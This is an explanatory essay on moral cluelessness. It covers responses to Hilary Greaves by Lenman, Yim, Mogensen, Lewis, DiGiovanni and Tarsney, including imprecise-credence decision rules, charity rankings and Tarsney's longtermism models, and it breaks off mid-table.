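# Responses to Hilary Greaves's cluelessness argument by Mogensen, Tarsney and others

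## What did Greaves argue in 2016, and does her distinction hold?

Cluelessness, in moral philosophy, means having no adequate basis for judging which of two acts has the better overall consequences. It arises because an act may have effects for thousands of years, and the agent can foresee only the nearest of them. Philosophers long treated this mainly as an objection to consequentialism, the family of moral theories on which only the goodness of an act's consequences makes it right or wrong. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves argued that the ignorance most earlier writers had worried about is harmless, but that another kind may not be, and that this other kind is surprisingly hard to describe.

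The problem matters especially to effective altruists and longtermists. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with a fixed amount of money or time, and they rely on charity rankings that count mostly near-term benefits. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future mainly determine what we ought to do. If nobody can judge the long run, the rankings may leave out most of what matters, and longtermists have no basis for choosing what to do. Greaves adds that the problem isn't limited to consequentialists, since any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

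### Lenman's objection

The modern debate starts with James Lenman's article "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000). Lenman imagines a bandit, Richard, in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. Richard has destroyed a village and, on a whim, spares the last survivor, a pregnant woman named Angie. She is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Hitler's crimes are among the consequences of Richard's mercy. Such a link is less unusual than it sounds. Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, points out that Hitler has roughly 2 to the power of 100 lines of descent running back to Angie's generation, vastly more than the number of people then alive. Most people of the time who had any twentieth-century descendants would therefore be among his ancestors.

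Killing, saving and matchmaking all change who comes to exist later, and those people in turn affect who exists after them. Lenman infers that the foreseeable consequences of an act are "a drop in the ocean" compared with its actual ones. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, an ethics handout from 2009, explains how this would refute consequentialism. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, then it is almost impossible to know whether most morally significant acts are right. Hitler's starting the Holocaust also changed who was born afterwards, so a consequentialist would have to say that we cannot know whether it was wrong, when we plainly can.

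One response is to accept our ignorance of the consequences and keep the moral theory. Slater, in a 2026 article in *The Journal of Ethics*, discusses this as an under-explored option, and Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, defends something close to it. Suppose the fate of the world depends on whether you pull a lever left or right, and you have no idea which way saves it. It would be odd to conclude that the fate of the world does not matter. That seems correct as a point about the truth of a moral theory, but it does not help the person at the lever decide. Greaves is interested in whether considering consequences can guide that person's choice at all.

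### Ripples and cancellation

Greaves first considers objective betterness, where one act is better than another if the history that would actually follow it is better. People judge this from foreseeable effects, but their judgment is reliable only if the remaining effects, taken together, would not reverse it. Philosophers have offered two reasons to think they would not.

G. E. Moore suggested in 1903, with some hesitation, that the effects of an act become trifling after enough time has passed. J. J. C. Smart, more confident, compared them in 1973 to the furthest ripples on a pond. Greaves answers with an example in which she stops on her way home from work to help an old lady across the road. Both of them then reach every later point of their journeys at slightly different times, and they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people were going to conceive a child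 that day, and a few seconds is enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, and the consequences of helping include everything that child does which the other would not have done, along with whatever follows from it. Much of this will matter more than helping one person across the road. The effects also don't diminish over time, because the number of altered identities grows from one generation to the next.

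The other suggestion is that these large effects, some good and some bad, will nearly cancel. Greaves replies with the theory of random walks. If each step is independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, the average position after *n* steps is zero, but the average *distance* from zero grows with the square root of *n*. It is about 80 after ten thousand steps and about 800 after a million. So the effects will almost certainly cancel in part, but their total is very unlikely to be near zero. Greaves therefore accepts that no one can justifiably have a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) much above 0.5 that either of two acts is objectively better than the other.

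This part of her argument assumes determinism, though a footnote says that relaxing the assumption would not matter for her purposes. Shiller's paper gives some reason to doubt that. If genuinely chancy events are common, an act leaves open an enormous set of futures, and the sets left open by two alternative acts will resemble each other much as two large random samples from one population do. Shiller illustrates this with two coins, one landing heads 98% of the time and the other tails 98% of the time. Someone starts with one coin and switches to the other whenever a toss goes against the current coin's bias. The chance that the hundredth toss agrees with the first coin's bias is a little under 51%. In the same way, Richard's mercy may have done almost nothing to the probability of a genocidal dictator in the twentieth century, even though Hitler himself could not have existed without it.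 Moore's ripples would then die away, if they are measured as changes in probability. The argument needs real chance in nature, which Shiller treats as an open question. It also covers only routine acts with no tendency to start a lasting trend, whereas the cases that end up troubling Greaves involve such tendencies.

### Expected value and the exact counterpart

People can choose well without knowing how their acts will turn out. The expected value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A one-in-ten chance of saving a million lives has a higher expected value than saving one life for certain, even though it will probably save nobody. Greaves calls one act subjectively better than another if its expected value is higher given the agent's credences when choosing.

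Helping the old lady might lead, through a long chain of accidents, to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. But any such story has a counterpart, "precisely as plausible as the original", in which the dictator appears because nobody helped. If each story has credence *p* and the dictator would make the world worse by *D*, the expected values of helping and of not helping both fall by *pD*, so the difference between them is unchanged however large *D* is. If every unforeseeable effect pairs off like this, foreseeable effects alone settle which act has the higher expected value. Only the difference between the acts matters, so nobody has to estimate the total expected value of either one, an impossible task that Fred Feldman had thought necessary. Greaves calls our ignorance of remote effects "simple cluelessness" when each story favouring one act has an equally plausible counterpart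 favouring the other.

The result also answers Lenman's drop-in-the-ocean objection. Lenman argued that the unforeseeable consequences of saving a life are so vast that the foreseeable benefit gives us only an extremely weak reason to do it. Chappell replies that the strength of this reason depends on the size of the benefit, and that vast unforeseeable consequences don't make the benefit any smaller.

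Lenman had anticipated the appeal to expected value and objected to its foundation. Equal credences in the two dictator stories presuppose a principle of indifference, which says that if someone's evidence bears no more on one of several mutually exclusive possibilities than on the others, that person must give them equal credence. Without some such principle, we could not fault a man who is 90% confident that helping would lead to the dictator but admits he has no reason to be. But the unrestricted principle contradicts itself, because there is more than one way to divide up the possibilities. Greaves's example is a book drawn from a shelf. Its cover is either red or not red, which suggests a credence of 1/2 in red. It is also one of *n* possible colours, which suggests 1/*n*. Perhaps neither division is natural, and the principle does not apply to book covers. Continuous quantities are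 harder to dismiss. If all you know is that a car took between one and two minutes to cover a mile, you could spread your credence evenly over the time, which gives 1/2 for a speed above 40 miles per hour. But you could also spread it evenly over the speed, which was between 30 and 60, and that gives 2/3.

Greaves thinks the many philosophers who reject the principle of indifference entirely go too far. The paradoxes refute the principle in its fully general form, but almost any true principle is a special case of some false one, so restricted versions may well be true. People reason by indifference about coins they know nothing about. Medical statisticians begin with a "flat" prior, which is an indifference assumption, and a patient who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for believing a doctor's figures. Greaves admits that she cannot state the right restrictions, but she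 thinks it intuitively clear that the old lady's case falls within them. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, had already taken a related but less optimistic view, that the principle has no independent defence but practical rationality cannot do without it.

Greaves's own example supports her better than the medical comparison does. The two dictator stories differ only in which act goes with which outcome, so there is one obvious way to divide the possibilities, whereas speed and time gave two rival ways. In a large medical trial, the data soon outweigh the statistician's prior, but no data are coming about the twenty-second century.

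### Complex cluelessness

The second half of the paper is more tentative. Greaves describes choices between two acts that meet three conditions:

1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of the first act would systematically tend to be substantially better.
2. There are some reasons to think the same of the second act.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

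This is complex cluelessness. Greaves's main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators ranked it near the top, based on a calculation that focused on the deaths of children under five. In slides for a talk on the same material, Greaves puts the cost at about $3,000 per such death averted. If the child lives another sixty healthy years, that is about $50 per year of healthy life.

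The nets have further effects that this calculation leaves out. A surviving child adds one person to the population for those sixty years and will probably have children too. Lower child mortality also changes how many children parents choose to have, by an amount that is hard to estimate. Greaves assumes for the sake of argument that the overall effect is a larger population. Some people think the world is already so overpopulated that the extra people would do more harm than the nets do good. Others have serious arguments that a larger population would be harmless or even beneficial. Emily Clough has raised a political worry, that when outsiders fund front-line health services, governments in poor countries provide less and their citizens demand less of them. The slides add changes in wealth, which could in turn change the risk of human extinction. Greaves thinks the total of these effects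 is almost certainly larger in size than sixty years of healthy life, but she cannot say whether it is a gain or a loss, even in expectation.

The exact-counterpart reply does not work here, because the cases for overpopulation and underpopulation rest on different considerations, and neither is the other with the acts swapped. One could still insist on a credence of 1/2 in each because the arguments are inconclusive. Greaves answers that no remotely plausible principle requires equal credence in a claim and its denial whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive. This seems right, since inconclusive evidence can still favour one side.

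Chappell tries to extend the earlier answer to these cases without any principle of indifference. He argues that effects nobody can know about give no reason for or against an act, so a saved life keeps its expected value of one life until a sceptic shows how to revise that figure. This is persuasive for effects that are truly unknown, but in the malaria case the reasons are known and people have long debated them. There, Chappell can say only that nobody has proposed a better figure. Keeping the original one may be a sensible policy for a small donor, but that does not show the figure is right.

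### Imprecise credences and three criteria

Greaves reports that some donors hold back, or give less than they otherwise would, because they keep worrying that their gift might do nothing or do harm. She calls this "decision discomfort" and asks whether anything in the theory of rationality would make sense of it.

A sceptic can say there is nothing to explain. Orthodox Bayesians hold that a rational agent always has precise credences. On this view, each donor settles on a probability for each hypothesis about population, calculates, and acts on the result. Two donors with the same evidence may reach different answers, but neither has any rational ground for unease. Greaves says this view may turn out to be correct.

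Greaves explores an alternative, on which the evidence in such cases is too thin to single out one probability function and a rational agent must remain neutral among several. The agent then has imprecise credences, which philosophers represent by a set of probability functions called the agent's representor. For example, a representor might contain just two functions. Giving to the bednet charity has an expected value 100 life-years higher than keeping the money on the first function, and 40 life-years lower on the second. The agent can then no longer follow the rule "maximise expected value", and Greaves considers three criteria that could replace it.

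| Criterion | When an act is permissible | Verdict on the bednet choice |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Unless some alternative has higher expected value on every function in the representor | Giving and keeping are both permissible |
| Restrictive | Only if no alternative has higher expected value on any function | Neither is permissible |
| Supervaluational | Determinately permissible if it maximises expected value on every function; determinately impermissible if it does so on none; otherwise indeterminate | Indeterminate for each |

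The first clause of the supervaluational criterion is ambiguous in the paper's accepted manuscript, so the table follows the version in the slides, which fits the verdicts Greaves draws from the criterion. Other writers call the liberal criterion the maximality rule, and Andreas Mogensen later based an argument about charity rankings on it.

She tests the criteria with Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer one. Sensible people in the ass's position just pick one without discomfort, so having to choose arbitrarily cannot fully explain what troubles the donor. Under the liberal criterion, however, giving and keeping are both permissible, just as choosing either pile is. The restrictive criterion turns the choice into a dilemma in which every option is wrong. Familiar moral dilemmas are painful because each option involves something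 abhorrent, such as killing, but the donor's options need not. If all the options are equally impermissible and there is nothing more to say about them, the donor may as well pick one, as in the ass's case.

Greaves thinks the remaining option, the supervaluational criterion, gives the most promising account she knows of. The donor wants to act permissibly and must do something definite, but it is indeterminate what is permissible. This account is vulnerable if "indeterminately permissible" is a moral status in its own right, because giving and keeping would then share that status and the comparison with the ass would return. Greaves says only that it arguably is not, because the real statuses are permitted, required and forbidden. Even if she is right, indeterminacy may not lead to discomfort. She cites Robbie Williams for the view that merely knowing one's act to be indeterminately permissible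 is not enough to produce it.

Greaves develops another route in the slides but leaves it out of the paper for brevity. Perhaps the agent must have precise credences, but the evidence permits many different ones and the choice among them is arbitrary. The ass also chooses arbitrarily, but its choice doesn't matter, while the donor's may matter a great deal. Complex cluelessness therefore doesn't depend on imprecise credences, even though most of the later dispute has involved them.

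### Everyday choices

Greaves's strongest doubt about her own account comes from ordinary decisions. A government's decision whether to go to war or raise taxes meets the three conditions, as does a person's decision about which job to take, whether to have children, how much to spend on clothes or whether to give up caffeine. There are good reasons on each side and no canonical way to weigh them. Yet most people make such decisions without agony, and we regard someone paralysed by every one of them as unwell. Greaves concludes that either the would-be donor's paralysis is also a pathology, or the three conditions fail to capture its cause.

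Greaves's own remarks suggest that the discomfort comes from the donor's purpose rather than the state of the evidence. The donor makes an optional sacrifice in order to do the most good, so it is especially galling not to know whether it does any. People who give up caffeine don't do it for the sake of the distant future. If this explanation is correct, imprecise credences have less to do with the discomfort than she supposes in the middle of the paper.

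### Yim's objection

Greaves's reassurance about simple cases requires that they stay simple. In a four-page discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, Yim (2019) argues that they do not, using Greaves's own example of helping an old lady. The old lady may tell her grandchildren about the stranger who helped her, to encourage them to help others. Children encouraged this way may grow up more charitable, and charitable adults may be more sympathetic to effective altruism. But the long-run effect of what effective altruists do is Greaves's leading example of complex cluelessness. Yim extends the argument to other morally important acts, which usually affect other people. Acts that affect other people tend to have some systematic influence, which has further systematic effects, and at least one of these effects is likely to involve complex cluelessness.

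Yim's objection works against the exact-counterpart reply. The counterpart of Yim's story would be one in which leaving the old lady at the kerb makes her grandchildren more charitable, and no one would think that equally plausible. Yim writes of what future research may show, but the objection does not depend on that research, because the two stories already differ in plausibility and so do not form the equally plausible pair that the reply requires.

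Greaves has a partial answer. In a footnote, she widens "foreseeable" to include any effect that an agent has clear overall reason to think likelier on one act than on another, however improbable it is. The grandchildren's kindness then simply counts in favour of helping. The difficulty comes at the next step, with their donations, where the reasons conflict. These effects are remote, but they may still be large enough to matter. If, to invent some figures, helping raises by one in a million the chance that a grandchild becomes a donor who prevents a hundred child deaths, it saves a ten-thousandth of a life in expectation. That is about two days of life if each child gains sixty years. The population effects of those survivals, which on Greaves's view may be good or bad and may outweigh the direct benefit, would also be measured in days, whereas the help saves the old lady perhaps a minute.

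So the helping case probably is complex, strictly speaking, and few acts that affect other people will be purely simple. Yim's conclusion that the distinction fails does not follow, because it still separates considerations that have a counterpart, such as the dictator story, from those that have none, such as the argument from overpopulation. An agent can still cancel the paired considerations, which is enough to dispose of the accidental ramifications Lenman relied on. But Greaves can no longer use the distinction to sort whole acts into those that should worry us and those that should not, except for acts such as moving a hand when nobody is looking.

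Yim concludes from this that cluelessness is more of a problem than Greaves believes. One could as easily conclude that it is less of one. If helping someone across a road meets all three conditions, and nobody thinks a decent person should hesitate to do it, then meeting the conditions is weak evidence that anything is wrong. Greaves already suspected this about choices involving clothes and caffeine.

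## Does cluelessness undermine rankings of charities, as Mogensen argues?

Greaves asked whether donors have any rational ground for worrying about bednets. Andreas Mogensen, another Oxford philosopher, uses the same considerations to challenge charity rankings. In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), published in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2021, he argues that a donor who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, an American charity that grants wishes to critically ill children.

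Few rankings of charities look safer than putting the Against Malaria Foundation above the Make-A-Wish Foundation. An average wish costs about $7,500, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation saves the life of a child under five for a little under $4,500. Peter Singer, a leading advocate of effective altruism, concludes that saving a life is better than making a wish come true. Mogensen replies that this holds only if all else is equal.

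### The argument

1. Almost all of the difference in expected value between the acts open to us comes from their possible effects on the far future.
2. The evidence about those effects is too thin and conflicting for precise credences. A rational donor therefore has imprecise ones, and on at least one function in the donor's representor Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value.
3. The maximality rule, which forbids an act only if some alternative is better on every function, is plausible enough that we cannot rule it out.
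4. So, for all we know, an impartial donor need not prefer the malaria charity.

Mogensen bases his claim about the far future on Nick Bostrom's estimates of how many people may yet live. On Bostrom's conservative estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Bednets presumably change that risk somewhat by affecting population, economic growth, the environment and the pace of invention. Even a tiny change in the risk would outweigh the benefit of saving the children's lives.

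Nobody knows the direction of that difference. Mogensen adopts Greaves's doubts about population and cites more of the research behind them. The Gates Foundation holds that preventing child deaths now makes the future population smaller, but some studies find that births fall by less than one for each death averted. Larger populations have historically produced more inventions, though they also put more strain on the natural world.

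Mogensen acknowledges that none of this proves that the donor's credences must be spread widely enough to include a function that favours Make-A-Wish. There is no accepted theory of how wide imprecise credences should be. Roger White formulated one candidate, on which they should cover every objective chance that the evidence leaves open. James Joyce refuted it with the example of a coin drawn from an urn in which each coin biased towards heads is matched by another equally biased towards tails. The coin could have almost any bias, but your credence in heads should plainly be 1/2. Mogensen therefore relies on the intuition that the donor's credences should be spread this widely, which he thinks is common enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who denies it.

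The claim about the maximality rule is also weaker than it may look. If we cannot exclude that rule, we should not say that donors are required to prefer the nets. But we cannot exclude ordinary expected value maximisation with precise credences either, so by the same reasoning we should not say that donors are free to choose. Mogensen's argument shows, at most, that defenders of the ranking have not yet justified it.

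### An invented example

The figures here are made up, but they show how the steps fit together. A donor can either save one child with nets or grant a wish worth a thousandth of a life, so the nets do 0.999 lives more direct good. The wish has no effect on the risk of extinction. The nets shift that risk by 10^-15, for the better with probability *q* and for the worse with probability 1 − *q*. With 10^16 future lives at stake, the shift is worth ten lives in either direction. The nets' advantage in expected value, counted in lives, is therefore

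0.999 + 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 9.001.

At *q* = 0.5 the long-run terms cancel and the nets win by 0.999. Suppose, though, that the evidence supports nothing narrower than a range for *q* from 0.3 to 0.7. The advantage then runs from −3.001 to 4.999. Neither gift is better on every function, so the maximality rule permits both and the donor prefers neither. (Greaves, who favoured the supervaluational criterion, would instead call it indeterminate which gift is permissible.)

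Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If the donor were exactly indifferent, any improvement in the nets would make the donor prefer them. But if the same money saved one more child, the nets' advantage would be 20*q* − 8.001, which runs from −2.001 to 5.999, and the donor would still have no preference. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. It is a problem for charity evaluators, who spend much of their time finding improvements of this kind. In the example, saving four extra children would be enough to make the donor prefer the nets, but only because the shift in extinction risk is so tiny. If the shift were 10^-12, it would take about 4,000.

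Mogensen conjectures that GiveWell's other top charities would fare no better against Make-A-Wish. Someone convinced that the far future matters most might instead give to projects that aim to reduce the risk of extinction. He doubts that this helps, because nobody has good evidence that such projects work and their effects are too remote for anyone to collect it. Donors would have to rely on intuitive guesses, which have done badly in fields where we can check them. His discussion is brief, and he says the question needs further study. Unlike bednets, a project designed to lower the risk starts with a reason to expect a good effect, so the claim that the evidence leaves open whether it helps or harms needs a separate argument.

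Mogensen is still "inclined to believe" that the orthodox rankings are true, but he knows of no decision theory that supports them, takes the long run seriously and does not understate our uncertainty. He compares himself to a philosopher who keeps a belief despite being unable to answer a sceptical argument against it.

### Testing the maximality rule

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrates an awkward consequence of the rule with two bets on a proposition H. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. You know that you will be offered both bets, one right after the other, and that your opinion about H will not change in between. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

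Suppose your credence in H ranges from 10% to 80%. The expected value of Bet A then runs from $12.50 down to −$5, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 up to $10. Under the maximality rule, you may decline Bet A and then Bet B, gaining nothing when accepting both would have guaranteed you $5. Nobody with a precise credence would decline both, because Bet A is favourable below 60% and Bet B above 40%. Elga concludes that perfectly rational agents always have precise credences.

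Mogensen counts this against the maximality rule but does not think it decisive. He points out that we can call the agent irrational only if we deny that a series of choices is rational whenever each choice in it is. Denying that seems reasonable. If the agent compares whole plans, the rule itself forbids declining both bets, because doing so is worse than accepting both on every function. The agent must then stick to the plan after declining Bet A, when Bet B on its own looks optional again. This problem does not arise in a single choice between two charities.

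A different problem appears with three or more options. Say the representor contains two functions. Act X is worth 10 on one and 0 on the other, act Y is worth 0 and 10, and act Z is worth 4 on both. Z is never the best act, but neither X nor Y beats it on both functions, so the maximality rule permits it. E-admissibility, on which an act is permissible only if it maximises expected value on at least one function, forbids Z. (Mogensen calls this the liberal rule, but it is not Greaves's liberal criterion.)

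With only two options the rules agree, so E-admissibility also permits the donor to choose Make-A-Wish over the nets. Real donors have thousands of options, and there the rules may disagree. On a function where the nets do harm by increasing the population, for example, a family planning programme should do better than granting a wish. If every function has some alternative that beats the wish, E-admissibility forbids the wish, while the maximality rule permits it unless a single alternative beats it on every function. Mogensen is not sure that suitable alternatives exist, because many programmes that looked sensible have failed or backfired. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if, out of everything a donor could fund, granting a wish came out best on any function at all. E-admissibility therefore probably excludes Make-A-Wish. That does not mean it favours the nets, which would also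 have to come out best on some function.

Mogensen gives two reasons for not adopting E-admissibility. The first is that its verdicts on a large set of options do not follow from preferences between pairs of them. The second concerns an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function yields both preferences, and Mogensen thinks a good rule should allow them. The second reason is not strong, since the two rules agree on any choice between two bets, and someone who is offered the pairs separately may choose this way under either rule.

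Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, offers a newer argument for excluding acts like Z, which is that randomising can beat them. Tossing a coin between X and Y is worth 5 on both functions, more than Z's 4. Jesse Clifton, a judge in the competition that Thornley's essay won, replied that this preference is unstable because, however the coin lands, the agent then no longer prefers the selected act to Z.

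The last rival Mogensen considers is gamma-maximin, which ranks each act by its lowest expected value on any function in the representor. It handles Elga's bets well, because an agent who takes Bet A will then take Bet B to remove the risk of loss, and one who looks ahead will see this and take both. But the rule makes everyone act as though the most pessimistic estimate of each option were correct. In the invented example, the nets' lowest value is −3 and the wish is always worth 0.001, so gamma-maximin *requires* the donor to grant the wish. Mogensen says rationality may permit such pessimism but surely does not demand it. The rule can also make people pay to avoid free information.

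### Lewis on fragile credences

All these rules assume that the donor's credences are imprecise. Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, agrees with Greaves and Mogensen that cluelessness is a deep problem, but thinks it would remain even if we knew that credences should be precise. Lewis sees no false precision in thinking about population growth, giving a best guess and adding that the guess is very uncertain.

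Lewis spends much of the essay on problems with representors. One credence function is enough to block a comparison that all the others support, even though we usually have some sense of which functions are more reasonable. Evidence may also fail to narrow a representor. If your credences about a coin's bias cover everything from 0 to 1, no run of tosses will narrow that range, because for any value in it, some function was insensitive enough to evidence at the start to end up there. Someone unsure whether bednets increase the population could likewise have a few functions that stay below 0.5 through several studies and a systematic review. Excluding those functions because they respond too little to evidence seems ad hoc to Lewis. We also have so little insight into our own representors that two equally reasonable descriptions of one person's uncertainty may lead to different conclusions.

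Mogensen now gives the complaint about vetoes some weight. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report his comments as a judge on Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), which proposes that one act can be preferable to another to a greater or lesser degree. One of Vinding's measures divides the gap between the midpoints of the two acts' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In the invented example, the nets score about 0.25, or 0.5 if they save one more child, so the measure reflects small improvements. Mogensen called the worries about the maximality rule "important and worth taking seriously" but was unsure what a graded answer to a yes-or-no question would mean. Clifton objected that the edges of a representor are too fuzzy to support such a calculation.

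Lewis's own account replaces imprecision with fragility. A credence is fragile if more thought would probably move it and resilient if it would not. Clicking "donate" a second later might cause a hurricane, but no amount of research would tell you which second to choose. Your even credence is therefore resilient and you can ignore the possibility, which is how Lewis understands simple cluelessness. In complex cases, such as whether economic growth in poor countries is good for the long run, your credence is fragile because you could find out a little more.

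The invented example can show the value of research. Suppose *q* is 0.5, and a month's research is equally likely to move it to 0.4 or to 0.6. Without the research, the donor buys nets and gains 0.999 lives over granting the wish. With it, the donor buys nets if *q* rises to 0.6, gaining 2.999 lives, and grants the wish if *q* falls to 0.4, because the nets would then do worse. The average gain is about 1.5 lives, so the research adds about half a life on this one gift, and far more for an organisation that advises thousands of donors. Lewis therefore thinks that effective altruists have spent too much effort on easy questions, such as how many deaths a net prevents, and too little on harder ones that matter more.

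Lewis still judges the malaria charity better than Make-A-Wish, but this judgment depends very little on the randomised trials, which make up most of the evidence people usually cite for it. It rests instead on guesswork that communities with fewer child deaths do better, and that the resulting growth tends to improve the long-term future.

Lewis defends the guesswork by appealing to forecasting. In December 2017 a public tournament asked whether another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. Lewis, who knew almost nothing about the politics of the 27 countries, put the chance at 10%, and no country scheduled one. Across many such questions, Lewis's average error score was about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the typical forecaster. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% scores 0.5. So quick guesses about murky questions did better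 than chance, and someone who had suspended judgment would have turned down good bets.

### DiGiovanni's case against best guesses

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, replies that suspending judgment is a different state of mind from making an uncertain guess. His example is someone who cannot say whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, and who then learns that an open letter in favour of a pause has 40,000 signatures, up from about 34,000. This is some evidence for the pause, and it ought to be decisive for a person whose credence was exactly 0.5, but most people in this position would remain as unsure as before. Fragility cannot explain this, because the slightest evidence would push even a fragile credence of 0.5 to one side.

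DiGiovanni's main argument for suspending judgment is that choosing one number over its neighbours is arbitrary when nothing in the evidence supports the choice. Lewis would say that we can at least weight the functions in the representor by how reasonable they seem. DiGiovanni answers that the same conflict usually returns when we try to set the weights. You can give a single number if someone insists on one, but giving it does not mean that you believe it.

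He also doubts that the forecasting record supports guesses about the far future. It shows that people's guesses carry information about the next year or so of politics, but we have no scored forecasts from which to judge whether that skill extends to the far future. The record also supports only limited precision, perhaps two decimal places, and long-run comparisons can depend on much finer differences. This is a good answer to Lewis's analogy, but it doesn't refute the smaller point that a guess with any tendency towards the truth is better than no guess if one has to choose and has nothing else to go on.

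DiGiovanni replies that when the maximality rule permits several acts, other moral reasons can decide between them. He also denies that the rule is absurdly permissive. It still rules out wandering blindly into the road, because no sensible probability function makes that the safer course. It gives no guidance when the aim is to improve the whole future impartially, but he thinks the problem may be that this aim is too ambitious.

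The ends of an interval are arbitrary too, as DiGiovanni admits, though he thinks less so than a single number. How much this matters depends on the stakes. In the invented example, the nets are better whenever *q* is above about 0.45. A donor whose range starts at 0.46 must therefore buy nets, while one whose range starts at 0.44 may grant the wish, and no one can introspect that finely. Lewis makes this complaint, and it is fair at these stakes. If the shift in extinction risk is 10^-12, however, the threshold rises to 0.49995. Then almost any range with 0.5 well inside it gives the same verdict, while the choice of a donor with a precise credence depends on the fourth decimal place. Mogensen's first premise is that the long-run stakes are very large compared with the direct benefits. If he is right, DiGiovanni's description fits the donor's position better.

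Lewis better explains why research is worth doing. Under the maximality rule, a study that narrows the donor's range without moving either end past the dividing line doesn't change which choices are permissible, and DiGiovanni accepts that some research would be futile for this reason. He also doesn't claim to have shown that beliefs about the far future must be so indeterminate. His essay defends suspending judgment as a rational option in general, so the width of the donor's credences about bednets still rests on Mogensen's original intuition.

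## Can we predictably improve the far future, on Tarsney's models?

If nobody can tell whether bednets help or harm the far future, a donor might instead fund a project designed to improve it. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney asks whether such a project could do more expected good than ordinary public health spending, given how badly people predict the far future. He mentions cluelessness as a closely related concern and cites Mogensen for a version of the challenge with imprecise credences, but the paper isn't a reply to Greaves. Tarsney's version assumes that rational agents have precise probabilities, that the value of a future is the total welfare in it, and that we should maximise expected value. These assumptions favour longtermism, so if it still fails under them, it fails because the far future is hard to predict.

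The further ahead we look, the more people there may be and the less we can predictably do for them. Tarsney asks whether our influence fades faster than the stakes grow. He knows of no body of forecasts for more than a century ahead that we could use to measure how fast it fades, so he builds two models and tries different rates.

### Persistence and nullifying events

The projects Tarsney considers aim to move the world into a lasting better state when it would otherwise have stayed in a worse one. Winning a good constitution does little for the far future if a coup soon abolishes it, or if the country would have adopted the same constitution ten years later anyway. Preventing human extinction looks more promising, because extinction is hard to undo. In Tarsney's main example, a foundation can spend $1 million on research into pandemic risks, hoping to raise the chance that humanity survives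 the next thousand years. The far future starts at the end of that period, at *t* = 0 in the models.

Two kinds of event can then cancel the project's effect. A later catastrophe may destroy civilisation anyway, so that surviving the first thousand years no longer makes a difference. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place. Tarsney calls both kinds "exogenous nullifying events" and assumes that they occur at a constant average rate of *r* per year, whatever the foundation chose. The probability that none has happened by time *t* is e^(−*rt*). The project makes no difference after the first such event, so *r* works like a discount rate on its benefits. If *r* is 0.001, the benefits fall to 37% of their original size after a thousand years and to less than 0.005% after ten thousand.

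### If humanity stays on Earth

The simpler of the two models, the steady state model, assumes that humanity never settles other star systems and that civilisation produces the same value every year:

EV(L) = p × v_e × ∫ e^(−rt) dt, with t running from 0 to t_f

EV(L) is the expected value of the longtermist project, *p* is the amount by which the project raises the probability of surviving the thousand years, *v_e* is the value that civilisation on Earth adds per year, and *t_f* is when the Earth becomes uninhabitable, which Tarsney puts at 500 million years.

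The alternative is to spend the $1 million on public health in poor countries. Using GiveWell's figure of about $3,000 per life saved and counting each life as 30 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), Tarsney estimates that this yields 10,000 QALYs. He calls that amount a valon and uses it as his unit of value, so the longtermist project has the higher expected value if EV(L) is above 1. Six billion people living good lives produce 600,000 valons a year, which is his figure for *v_e*.

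To estimate *p*, Tarsney supposes that all of humanity works only on survival for a thousand years. He thinks it very safe to assume this would raise the chance of success by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the 10^16 hours available, so *p* is 0.01 × 2 × 10^-12 = 2 × 10^-14. He considers this much too low, since money spent early should achieve more than the average. One estimate he cites for comparison implies a *p* of at least 10^-7.

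The result can be worked out by hand. Unless *r* is extremely small, the integral is very nearly 1/*r*, so

EV(L) ≈ 2 × 10^-14 × 600,000 / r = 1.2 × 10^-8 / r.

This exceeds 1 only if *r* is below about 1.2 × 10^-8, or fewer than one nullifying event every 83 million years. Tarsney thinks the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth may alone be higher than that. Even with no nullifying events, the project would be worth only 6 valons.

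The threshold is very sensitive to the other inputs, however. If *p* is 10^-10 and far-future civilisation produces a hundred times as much value per year as today's, *p* × *v_e* becomes 0.006. The project then wins whenever *r* is below about 0.006, or one event every 170 years, which Tarsney finds entirely realistic. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 500,000, and nobody has good evidence for choosing between the sets of figures behind them.

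### If humanity settles the stars

The cubic growth model assumes that humanity eventually spreads outwards in all directions at a constant speed. The number of stars it has reached then grows roughly with the cube of time:

EV(L) = p × ∫ [v_e + v_s × n((t − t_l)s)] × e^(−rt) dt, with t running from 0 to t_f

| Symbol | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Increase in the probability of surviving the next thousand years | 2 × 10^-14 |
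| v_e | Value added on Earth per year | 600,000 valons |
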